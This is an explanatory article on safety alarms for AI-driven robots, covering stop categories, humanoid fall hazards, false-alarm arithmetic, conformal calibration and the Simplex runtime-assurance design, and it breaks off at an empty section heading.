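# Safety alarms in AI-driven robots: how they detect and stop unsafe actions, and what evidence justifies trusting them

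## What can go wrong, and the parts of a robot's alarm

A safety alarm is the part of a robot that detects trouble while the robot is working, then stops the robot, changes its behaviour or calls a person. Factories have used simple versions for decades, such as a switch in a fence gate that cuts the motors, or a light beam across an opening that does the same when somebody walks through it. Newer robots take their movements from machine-learning models, and some of them work in warehouses, streets and homes without fences. They need alarms too, but these are harder to design because nobody can list in advance everything they should catch.

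### Fenced arms and learned policies

The classic industrial robot is an arm that repeats a path. A technician steers it through the movement with a handheld control, the controller stores the positions, and the arm runs through them until somebody changes the program. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, this movement is predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same (though a long program may contain rare movements that surprise people). Because of this predictability, a team can assess the hazards with a method that is laborious but finite. The team lists every task that anyone will do near the robot, down to changing the lamp above it. It then lists the hazards of each task, rates them by how bad the injury could be, how often someone is exposed and how easily that person could get out of the way, and picks a safeguard. Two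 identical robots in one plant need separate assessments, since one may stand by a wall and the other by a walkway.

The usual safeguard is to keep people away from the robot. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) starts the history with Robert Williams, who climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979 to fetch parts by hand. A one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. Keep-out zones and sensors followed over the next decades.

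A learned policy is a program, produced by training, that turns a robot's sensor readings, and often an instruction, into actions. The robot has no stored path to follow. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a large pretrained model. It takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. If someone types "put the cups away", the model computes movements for the cups and cupboard in view. No engineer wrote a rule for that kitchen that someone could inspect.

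The task list now needs a row for every combination of instruction and scene. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe a household robot arm. Pots and clothes differ from home to home, so every new household differs from the training conditions. They argue that engineers generally cannot identify every feature of the surroundings that affects a learned component, and therefore cannot prove safety without making restrictive assumptions.

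A learned policy can return exactly the same movement for exactly the same input. It is hard to predict because the same input hardly ever occurs twice, and nobody knows in advance what movement a somewhat different input will produce. People in the industry often contrast "deterministic" robots with "probabilistic" ones, as in a 2026 Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried, but those terms are slightly inaccurate.

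### Four kinds of unexpected event

The simplest kind of failure is a fault in the machine, such as a knee joint that stops responding, a cable that picks up interference, or a motor that wears out. Some faults develop gradually. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone whose motors degrade until the learned model that predicts its flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

In other cases the robot works properly but its sensor readings change. For example, an operator might fly a drone at night when its vision model was trained on daytime pictures. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. If *p(x)* is how often each input *x* occurs, and *p(y|x)* is the chance that *y* is the right answer for that input, then at night *p(x)* changes while *p(y|x)* stays the same. The correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian",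 but the camera now produces images that were rare or absent in training.

People's actions can also lead to accidents. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence and was crushed by a robot's arm. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. OSHA describes another case, in which a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the sensor and robot both working as designed, the clean reflector restored the signal and the robot resumed its path, striking the worker.

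The last kind is a familiar scene in which the usual action is wrong. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) recreates two failures of Tesla cars in simulation: one involving a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, the other a billboard with a realistic picture of a stop sign. A car's vision system can recognise the lights and the sign correctly and the car can still respond wrongly, because neither is directing traffic. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist George Pappas gives an everyday example for robots with hands, which can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

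The sorting matters because different problems show up in different places. A failed knee joint shows up in the robot's own measurements because it no longer follows commands. Darkness shows up in the image statistics, and a person shows up on a presence sensor if the sensor covers that spot. The billboard shows up in none of these, so an alarm for it has to draw on what the scene means. The 2023 researchers therefore used a language model, which flagged the truck and the billboard and passed ordinary lights and signs as normal. Their two reconstructed scenes show that such an alarm is possible but don't establish its error rate.

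### From sensor to safe state

Sinha and colleagues use a delivery drone as a running example. Such a drone might fly into dusk with a vision model trained on daylight images.

The vision model marks the obstacles it finds in the camera frame. A monitor runs alongside it, watching the robot while it works and scoring how likely trouble is. Here, the monitor scores how far the vision model's output on this frame can be trusted. It can't simply use the vision model's own confidence, because image classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Monitors come in many forms. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), researchers turned each camera image into a written description and had several language models label it "Normal" or "Anomaly", with a confidence score.

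The alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold that the designers have fixed. A low threshold will give the drone false alarms (alarms with no danger present), and a high one will lead to misses (dangers with no alarm).

The alarm triggers a response, in this case a fallback, which is the behaviour that takes the robot to a safe state. A safe state is a condition that the robot can reach and hold without endangering anyone. For a drone, that normally means being on the ground with the rotors off, away from places such as busy roads. The drone has to choose where to land just when its camera has become unreliable, so the fallback may need another sensor or source of information. Sinha and colleagues count this among the problems that nobody has properly solved for complex robots.

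All of this has to happen in time to prevent harm. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second, needs 20 metres to brake, and raises the alarm 30 metres from a tree. It can fly another 10 metres before it must start braking to avoid the tree, so the lead time is about two thirds of a second.

No human operator can read a message and act on it in two thirds of a second, so this alarm must act by itself. Other alarms have time to call a person. For example, a household arm that meets an unfamiliar object can leave it alone, send a question and safely wait for an answer. A person can supply judgement that the robot lacks, but safety then depends on what that person knows. Urada's colleagues stood by because they did not know the robot's controls, or that opening the fence would have switched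 it off.

Many monitors detect whether an input is unusual, not whether it is dangerous. Sinha and colleagues compare two objects that the drone's vision model might overlook, a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree, which is less unusual but more dangerous. A monitor that scores only novelty could raise a false alarm over the bird and miss the hot water, since kettles and hands are both ordinary in a kitchen. A useful score must reflect what the robot is about to do and how much harm a mistake would cause. It must also distinguish isolated errors from lasting ones. Overlooking an object in a single frame may do no harm at low speed, but darkness degrades every frame until morning.

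### Emergency stops and protective stops

In industrial practice the response is usually a stop, and engineers distinguish two kinds by what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop, typically by hitting a red button. A safeguard triggers a protective stop. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* gives the example of a presence sensor wired to a safety input on the robot's controller. ABB treats the emergency stop as a complement to such safeguards, not a substitute for them. An emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button, and the person in danger may be pinned on the far side of the machine.

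Stops are also classified by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a halt under power, then cuts it. A category 2 stop halts the machine and leaves the power on. Emergency and protective stops can each belong to more than one category; on ABB's robots, the installer can set either one to category 0 or 1. OSHA describes category 2 stops on robots that share space with workers. Such a robot may slow down when someone comes near, stand still under monitoring when that person comes closer, and resume once the area is clear. Any movement during the standstill triggers an immediate stop.

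The safe state for an arm bolted to the floor is standing still with the brakes on, and cutting the power generally gets it there. But OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm that loses pressure can drop onto a worker. A stop can also interrupt any robot mid-task, with a load in the air or a part half inserted. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore advises engineers to approve in advance the states in which a robot may break off, then test the robot by withdrawing permission to continue at random moments and comparing its behavior with the plan.

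### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Most robot safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A two-legged robot has trouble meeting this requirement because its motors keep it upright with constant small corrections, and without power it falls. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms and warn that a machine this size could trap whatever it falls on, including pets and toddlers. According to *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by a vendor of safety products, the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

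A category 2 stop leaves the power on, but the robot stays upright only while its balance control works. That control is now often a learned policy too. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes engineers training a neural network over many simulations to control whole-body balance and coordination. An alarm on such a robot cannot shut off the network and keep the robot upright unless the designers have supplied a separate backup controller.

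A humanoid robot can also fall when every part is working, because its balance depends on its posture, the floor and whether anyone bumps into it. Prather and Keller point out that the usual reliability measure, dangerous failures per hour, suits components that break at random rather than falls like these. When they wrote, there was no standard test of a robot's ability to recover its balance, and the dedicated safety standard, ISO 25785-1, was still in preparation.

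Makers have had to find their own solutions, and Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company did so for Digit, its warehouse humanoid. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility moved the safety computer on board, where it can step in if the main control system makes a bad decision, and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and it kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

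Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to do without them. Sensors detect people, and a separate safety controller triggers a response if someone comes too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* reports that the robot can slow down or steer around a distant person, and can stop, sit or switch off its motors as the person gets closer. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This is a sensible fallback because it leaves the robot little distance to fall.

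Sitting down takes time and requires working legs. If it took two seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would cover 3 metres, and at a blind corner the person may first appear closer than that. Digit 5 also weighs 129 kilograms, about twice the average that Prather and Keller found. Customers get early access only in 2027, so the public evidence so far consists of a video and the company's descriptions.

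Kneeling is a way for a working robot to respond when a person comes near. The German company Neura Robotics has a plan for when the robot itself malfunctions. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint on the 80-kilogram 4NE1 stops responding, the robot will try to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself like an imploding building. A controlled collapse keeps the weight within a small patch of floor instead of throwing it a body's length in an unpredictable direction. It does not protect a person who is already within that patch or whom the robot is holding.

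Both manoeuvres also move a heavy body suddenly, and Prather and Keller caution that recoiling or swinging a limb to stay upright may endanger someone nearby. Some makers have avoided the problem by building robots without legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," says its co-founder Yuzhe Qin. If that is also true when the arms are extended and carrying a load, cutting the power leaves the robot standing in place.

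## The arithmetic of false alarms and missed dangers

Suppose the designers of the delivery drone record its monitor's scores on many safe flights and many dangerous ones, then draw a histogram for each group. The dangerous flights score higher on average, but the histograms overlap. Some safe flights score high because of an odd shadow, and some dangerous ones score low because nothing in the image looks unusual.

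Signal detection theory describes this overlap mathematically. The threshold is a vertical line through both histograms. Dangerous flights to the right of the line are hits and those to the left are misses, while safe flights to the right are false alarms. Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the designers need a monitor that moves the histograms further apart.

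Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, used a simulated alert at two thresholds. With a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of 46 aircraft on conflicting paths and wrongly flagged 10 of 34 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it caught 42 and wrongly flagged 16, six more of each. The lower threshold barely changed the distance between the histograms for conflicting and harmless aircraft, which psychologists measure in standard deviations and call d′ (about 1.3 with the neutral threshold and 1.4 with the lower one).

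AUROC, the usual measure of how well a monitor separates the groups, is the probability that a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common danger is, so it is useful for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how an alarm will behave in use. For example, if both histograms are bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 95% of dangers and flags 5% of safe flights has an AUROC of 0.99, but nearly all of its alarms are still false when danger is rare.

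### Rare dangers make most alarms false

An episode is one attempt at a task, such as one delivery. If 1 in 1,000 episodes is dangerous, then 100,000 episodes include 100 dangerous ones. A monitor that catches 95% of these raises 95 true alarms. If it also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe episodes, it raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are true.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of episodes that are dangerous, *H* the share of dangers that the monitor catches and *F* the share of safe episodes that it flags. Then

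share of alarms that are true = π*H* / (π*H* + (1 − π)*F*).

The table applies it to three cases, each with 95% of dangers caught.

| Dangerous episodes | Safe episodes flagged | True alarms per 100,000 episodes | False alarms per 100,000 episodes | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 43 in 100 | 5% | 40,850 | 2,850 | 93% |

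The last row is there because robots fail far more often in laboratory tests than anyone would accept in use. In Mahato and Ren (2026), *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, a VLA called OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 simulated episodes even with an undisturbed camera. A monitor could look excellent at that failure rate, yet with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, almost all its alarms could be false on a robot that rarely fails. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to calculate a lower bound on the share of alarms that are true, and get 58% to 71%. That bound also depends on how often the robot fails, so it would be much lower for a reliable robot.

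Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of danger after an alarm are the odds beforehand multiplied by *H*/*F*. For the monitor in the table's first row, *H*/*F* is 19, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 19:999. The alarm is informative even though it is usually false. Silence is informative too, since only 5 of about 94,900 silent episodes are dangerous, or about 1 in 19,000. For half the alarms to be true, *H*/*F* would have to reach 999.

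Reaching the table's middle row requires a better monitor, because raising the threshold of the 95%/5% monitor makes it miss more dangers. Assuming its histograms are bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to flag only 0.1% of safe episodes catches just 58% of dangers. About 37% of the alarms are true at that setting.

Engineers have long faced this problem with other alarms. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings will be true, even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. According to Wickens and Colcombe, well over half the alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false.

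### Checking at every step

These figures count whole episodes, but a monitor may check the robot several times a second, and each check could raise a false alarm. If each check has a 0.1% chance of doing so and the checks are independent, about 26% of safe episodes with 300 checks will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). To reduce that to 0.1% of episodes, designers would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 300,000 checks.

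Successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so real checks are not independent. If all 300 steps always agreed, the false-alarm rate per episode would be 0.1%, the same as for a single step. If they agreed in blocks of 30, an episode would amount to ten independent checks and the rate would be about 1%. With any form of dependence, the rate per episode cannot exceed 300 × 0.1% = 30%. The expected number of falsely flagged steps is always 0.3 per episode, so when steps tend to agree, false alarms occur in fewer episodes but last longer.

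That helps whoever has to answer the alarms, but dependence between frames also makes the monitor more likely to miss a danger entirely. A monitor that catches a danger in half of all frames would miss it in all ten of ten independent frames only about once in a thousand times. If the frames are nearly identical, a monitor that misses the danger in one will probably miss it in the next nine.

A monitor can be good at ranking steps by risk and still raise frequent false alarms. Mahato and Ren's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.972 at picking out the steps shortly before a failure, yet it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with an undisturbed camera. A common remedy is to add up the scores over the last few steps, so that one odd frame cannot set off the alarm. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that alarms based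 on single steps flagged most successful episodes and that a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms. However, the window takes time to fill, which shortens the lead time before a failure.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A designer who can put a price on each error can calculate the best threshold. Let *p* be the probability of danger, given what the monitor has measured. Raising the alarm costs C_false if the situation is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Staying silent costs C_miss if the situation is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

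*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound when the probability of danger exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Wickens and Colcombe observe that designers of real alarms typically set thresholds low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms.

The formula assumes that a true alarm always prevents the harm. If it does so only half the time, perhaps because it often comes too late, a true alarm avoids only half of C_miss on average, and the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. If the alarm always comes too late, it is never worth raising.

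A threshold of 0.1% equals the base rate in the example above, so the alarm should go off whenever the situation looks even slightly more dangerous than average. For bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is then almost exactly where the histograms cross. This is the monitor that catches 95% of dangerous situations and goes off in 5% of safe ones, so that only 2% of its alarms are true. That setting is optimal for these costs, though an engineer who saw that 98% of the alarms were false could conclude that it was badly set.

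A fleet of 100 robots that each complete 200 episodes a day would have 20 dangerous episodes and raise about 1,018 alarms, of which 19 are true. If one operator handled them all in an eight-hour shift, an alarm would arrive every 28 seconds on average. At a minute per check, the day's alarms would take 17 hours. The formula is wrong here because it treats the harm from each false alarm as independent of the others. The thousandth false alarm of the day does more harm than the first, because the operator has other alarms to check and because people respond less to alarms that are usually false.

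An automatic response can avoid this problem if it disrupts the robot's work only a little. Suppose a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000 units, while calling a person causes a loss of 1 and slowing down for a moment causes a loss of 0.01, whether or not there is any danger. Suppose also that slowing down prevents half of the harm and a call prevents 90% of it.

Slowing down saves 500*p* on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 0.01/500, or 0.002%. Calling a person instead costs another 0.99 and saves another 400*p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 0.25%. If the robot could not slow down, calling would be worthwhile above 1/900, or 0.11%. Being able to slow down automatically therefore lets the robot react earlier and more than doubles the threshold for calling a person.

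This is the theoretical case for graded thresholds, with a mild response at a low probability of danger and a more disruptive one at a higher probability. It depends on the mild response being safe and causing little disruption. Slowing a wheeled robot usually meets that condition, but dropping a 129-kilogram humanoid to its knees beside somebody does not. The case also depends on lead time, because calling for human help prevents no harm if nobody can respond in time, however high *p* is.

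### Conformal calibration

Thresholds that weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed dangers apply to probabilities, but most monitors don't produce probabilities. A score of 0.41 might correspond to a 40% chance of danger or a 0.01% chance. Estimating probabilities as small as 0.1% directly would take thousands of episodes, including some dangerous ones. Many robotics researchers therefore settle for a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, which they set using conformal prediction. This method uses past data to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate within a bound if new cases resemble the old ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version that needs only normal data.

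Here is a small example for a robot arm.

1. The team lets the robot complete nine successful episodes that played no part in training the monitor. It notes the highest score in each: 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.27, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.58.
2. It chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, here 20% of successful episodes.
3. It computes (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounding up if necessary, where *n* is the number of episodes. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8.
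4. It takes the eighth-lowest score, 0.41, as the threshold. The alarm goes off whenever a score exceeds 0.41.

If nothing distinguishes the next successful episode from the nine old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks when all ten are ordered from lowest to highest. It exceeds 0.41 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, and the chance of that is 2 in 10. This argument doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, or any knowledge of how the monitor works. Because the team used the highest score in each episode, the 20% covers a false alarm at any point in the episode, however strongly the steps depend on one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for a monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree.

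The "+ 1" matters when there are few episodes. Standard software would calculate the plain 80th percentile of the nine scores as about 0.34, and the real false-alarm rate could then be as high as 30%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a percentile without the correction, so it calls its error level approximate.

An alarm calibrated on nine successful episodes cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10%, because a new successful episode has a 10% chance of scoring higher than all nine. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 successful episodes. Römer and colleagues calibrated on ten episodes for each of their physical tasks and averaged their results over target rates from 1% to 10%. Ten episodes cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the theory could not guarantee most of those targets.

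The 20% is also an average over all the sets of nine episodes the team might have collected. By chance, the team could draw nine unusually calm episodes and set the threshold too low. With nine episodes, there is a 7% chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 40%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keep the actual rate between 8% and 12% when the target is 10%.

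The false-alarm rate is also an average over situations. If a robot does 90% of its work in daylight and 10% at dusk, an alarm that never goes off in daylight and always goes off at dusk has a false-alarm rate of 10%. A team that foresees this difference can calibrate the alarm separately for each condition if it has enough episodes of both.

The guarantee also doesn't cover misses. Even a monitor whose scores are random noise would get its promised 20% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only about 20% of dangers. Limiting the miss rate requires examples of dangerous situations. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply the same ranking argument to dangerous cases only. With *M* dangerous examples, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee without sounding the alarm every time is about 1/(*M* + 1). Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate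 therefore requires at least 19 examples, and they advise about 30 to keep false alarms low. They also prove a lower limit on false alarms for systems that rely only on the ranking of scores. With nine dangerous examples and a 5% target miss rate, such a system must flag at least half of all safe situations.

Thirty examples is a small sample statistically, but if the examples are of people being struck by a robot, the team has to stage, simulate or wait for each one. A 0.1% miss rate would require about a thousand examples.

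### When new episodes differ from the old ones

These guarantees all depend on exchangeability, which means that every order in which the cases might have occurred is equally likely, so the newest case is not systematically different from the earlier ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds on a two-armed robot, lists ordinary ways this assumption can fail: wear, sensor drift, changed surroundings and different behaviour by the operator. A new task can also break the assumption, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that unseen tasks are by definition unavailable during calibration.

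Suppose the nine calibration episodes took place in daylight and dusk adds 0.2 to every score. Five of the nine would then exceed 0.41, so an alarm with a promised false-alarm rate of 20% would go off in more than half of harmless episodes. Scores can also fall. If a camera freezes on a normal-looking picture, the monitor may keep reporting low scores while the robot moves towards somebody.

Unexpected dangers are a worse problem for the theory because neither of its bounds covers them. The bound on false alarms applies only to normal episodes, and the bound on misses applies only to dangers that resemble earlier ones. The monitor may still catch an unexpected danger, but the conformal guarantee is not evidence that it will, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

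Researchers have proposed several ways to restore the guarantee when conditions change. The most direct is to recalibrate, which Luo and colleagues argue is practical because their method needs so few examples. However, the robot has to operate under the new conditions, or in a good simulation of them, before the guarantee holds again.

Another option is to give more weight to the calibration episodes that most resemble present conditions. If the robot now works mostly at dusk, the dusk episodes count for more. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this restores the guarantee if the designers know how much more likely each input has become and the right answer for each input has not changed. But the method cannot help if nobody recorded any episodes at dusk.

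Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, measure how much the guarantee weakens when the designers do not know the shift exactly. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. In the form that Angelopoulos and Bates present, the error rate rises by at most twice the weighted average distance between old and new cases. If that distance is 0.1 throughout, a 10% false-alarm rate could rise to nearly 30%. However, nobody knows the distance in advance, least of all for an unforeseen event.

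*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) builds in a safety margin that covers every shift up to a chosen size. Lin, Dutta and colleagues tested such a margin on simulated cars in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025). In separate tests, they removed some of the beams from a car's laser scanner, added noise to all the scanner's readings, or put more vehicles on the track. Each change caused a shift too large for the method to guarantee 90% reliability.

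Lin and colleagues prefer a threshold that adjusts itself. Their monitor predicts how much clearance the car will have and subtracts a margin for error. When a prediction overestimates the clearance by more than the margin, the rule tends to widen the margin, and when the margin was sufficient, the rule tends to narrow it slightly. This works under any shift, but only as a long-run average. With their settings and a target error rate of 10%, the gap between the actual and target rates after *T* steps is at most 181/*T*. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point takes about 18,000 steps. Over 200 steps, which is the longest run in one of their tests and more than enough time for an accident, the bound is 0.9, which rules out almost nothing.

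The rule also requires checking whether each prediction was right. A car can measure its distance from a wall a moment later, but when an arm stops because a hand might get in its way, there is no way to check whether the hand would have been there. The adjusting threshold caught more collisions in most tests but raised more false alarms, although retraining the predictor on its own errors partly offset this. Lin and colleagues also gave the monitor perfect information about the map, the car's position and every obstacle, which a real robot does not have.

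The most practical repair may be to return no threshold when the calibration data cannot support the targets. Podolinsky and colleagues' method does this while calibrating the false-alarm rate and the rate of timely hits together. It returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. In the other runs, both targets held on familiar tasks every time. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on the same tasks, which is unsurprising because its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

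On unfamiliar tasks, the ordinary threshold met its target in at most 21% of runs, while the joint method met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of the runs it had accepted. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on one benchmark and is no longer guaranteed. A refusal can show a team that it has too little data for its targets, but not that a task is missing from the data.

### Two monitors with one camera

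Two monitors that each miss 5% of dangers will together miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% only if they fail independently. In general, the chance that both miss a danger is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it *when the first already has*. That conditional chance can be anywhere up to 100%.

Suppose both monitors use the same camera, and low sun blinds it in 2% of dangerous episodes, so both miss all of those. If each monitor misses 5% of dangers overall, it must also miss about 3% of the remaining ones. If those other misses are independent, the pair misses about 2.1% of dangers, roughly eight times the 0.25% we get by multiplying the two 5% miss rates. Adding ten more monitors on the same camera would not bring the figure below 2%. Safety engineers call an event that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure.

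Monitors can fail together because they share a camera or because they share training data. Two monitors trained on the same successful episodes may classify the same dangerous scene as normal, even if their designs differ. A monitor may also fail together with the policy it checks. Mahato and Ren's monitor reads OpenVLA's internal activations, so whatever corrupts the policy's view of the scene also corrupts the monitor's evidence that something is wrong.

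Römer and colleagues use two scores, one measuring how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and the other how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. The alarm goes off only if both scores are high. If the scores were independent, their separate 10% bounds on false alarms would multiply to 1%. But they are not independent, because both come from the same policy and the same cameras, so the researchers claim only the original 10% for the pair.

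Combining two monitors can reduce either false alarms or misses, but it makes the other error worse. If both monitors must agree before the alarm sounds, there are fewer false alarms, but the alarm misses whatever either monitor misses, so two monitors that each miss 5% of dangers can together miss up to 10%. If either monitor can trigger the alarm, there are fewer misses, but the two monitors' false alarms can add up. With one type of threshold, Römer and colleagues' pair caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful episodes when both scores had to agree. When either score was enough, it caught every failure but raised no alarm in only 5% of successful episodes.

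The same dependence can exist across a fleet. Luo and colleagues point out that a conformal guarantee limits the chance of a miss in each dangerous situation but allows misses to coincide. With a 5% miss rate, 100 robots that each meet one danger every morning will miss five on average. They could miss about five every morning, or none on nineteen mornings and all 100 on a foggy twentieth. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, but in the second the fleet's owner faces 100 misses at once. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in two driving datasets, which is reassuring for ordinary traffic but does not rule out a rare event that affects every car at once.

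Designers can reduce common causes of misses by giving the monitors different kinds of sensor, such as a camera for one and force sensors in the robot's joints for the other, and by training them on different data. To check whether this worked, they have to run both monitors on the same dangerous episodes and count how many both miss. Showing with 95% confidence that the pair misses no more than 0.25% of dangers takes about 1,200 dangerous episodes, with none missed by both monitors.

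## Proofs that a monitor can keep a robot safe, and what they assume

A conformal threshold's guarantee doesn't cover dangers unlike those in its calibration data. Control engineers can also limit an unpredictable policy without using probabilities, by letting it drive only while a simple backup, such as braking, could still prevent an accident. If that condition holds at every moment, the robot is safe whatever the policy does. The proof is short, but its assumptions are hard to establish outside a laboratory.

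For example, a wheeled robot might be driving at 1.5 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot's brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow it at 2 m/s². It covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres before the brakes respond and 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.56 metres while braking, so it needs about 0.86 metres to stop. This takes 0.95 seconds, in which the person covers 1.52 metres. The brake command therefore has to come when they are at least about 2.4 metres apart. If it comes at 2 metres, the robot is still moving at 0.42 m/s when it reaches the person.

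A robot 2 metres from a person is already in an unsafe state if it can't stop in time, even though it hasn't hit anyone. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set contains only the states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules forever, given what its brakes and motors can do. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't crashed yet, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time.

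### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance is a design in which a trusted monitor and a trusted backup controller limit what an untrusted controller can do. Its classic form, the Simplex architecture, repeats four steps many times a second.

1. The untrusted controller, here the learned policy, proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the robot's motion to predict the state that this command would produce by the next check.
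3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the robot carries out the command.
4. If not, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose the robot is in the safe set now. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is in the safe set, because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup takes over, and the next state is still in the safe set because the set contains only states that the backup can keep safe. The same argument applies at every later step.

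This proof doesn't depend on the policy's design, so a company can retrain its VLA without redoing it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof also gets no harder as the policy gets more complex. This makes Simplex attractive for models that nobody knows how to verify. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose it as the final safeguard for robots built on large pretrained models.

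Calculating the safe set takes most of the work. The backup will sometimes fail if the calculated set is too large, and will interrupt the policy unnecessarily if it is too small. Engineers can calculate a region in advance, which makes the check fast, but the methods that yield a proof usually cover only part of the true safe set. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, recover some of the missing part by calculating regions for several backup controllers and operating conditions, then picking the relevant ones while the robot drives. They tested this on a mobile robot that followed a path under a learned controller. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

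Designers must also decide when to return control to the policy. If the policy regains control as soon as the robot is inside the safe set, it may steer the robot straight back to the boundary, and control will switch repeatedly between the policy and the backup. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a stated condition is met, such as a person's approval.

### Black-Box Simplex

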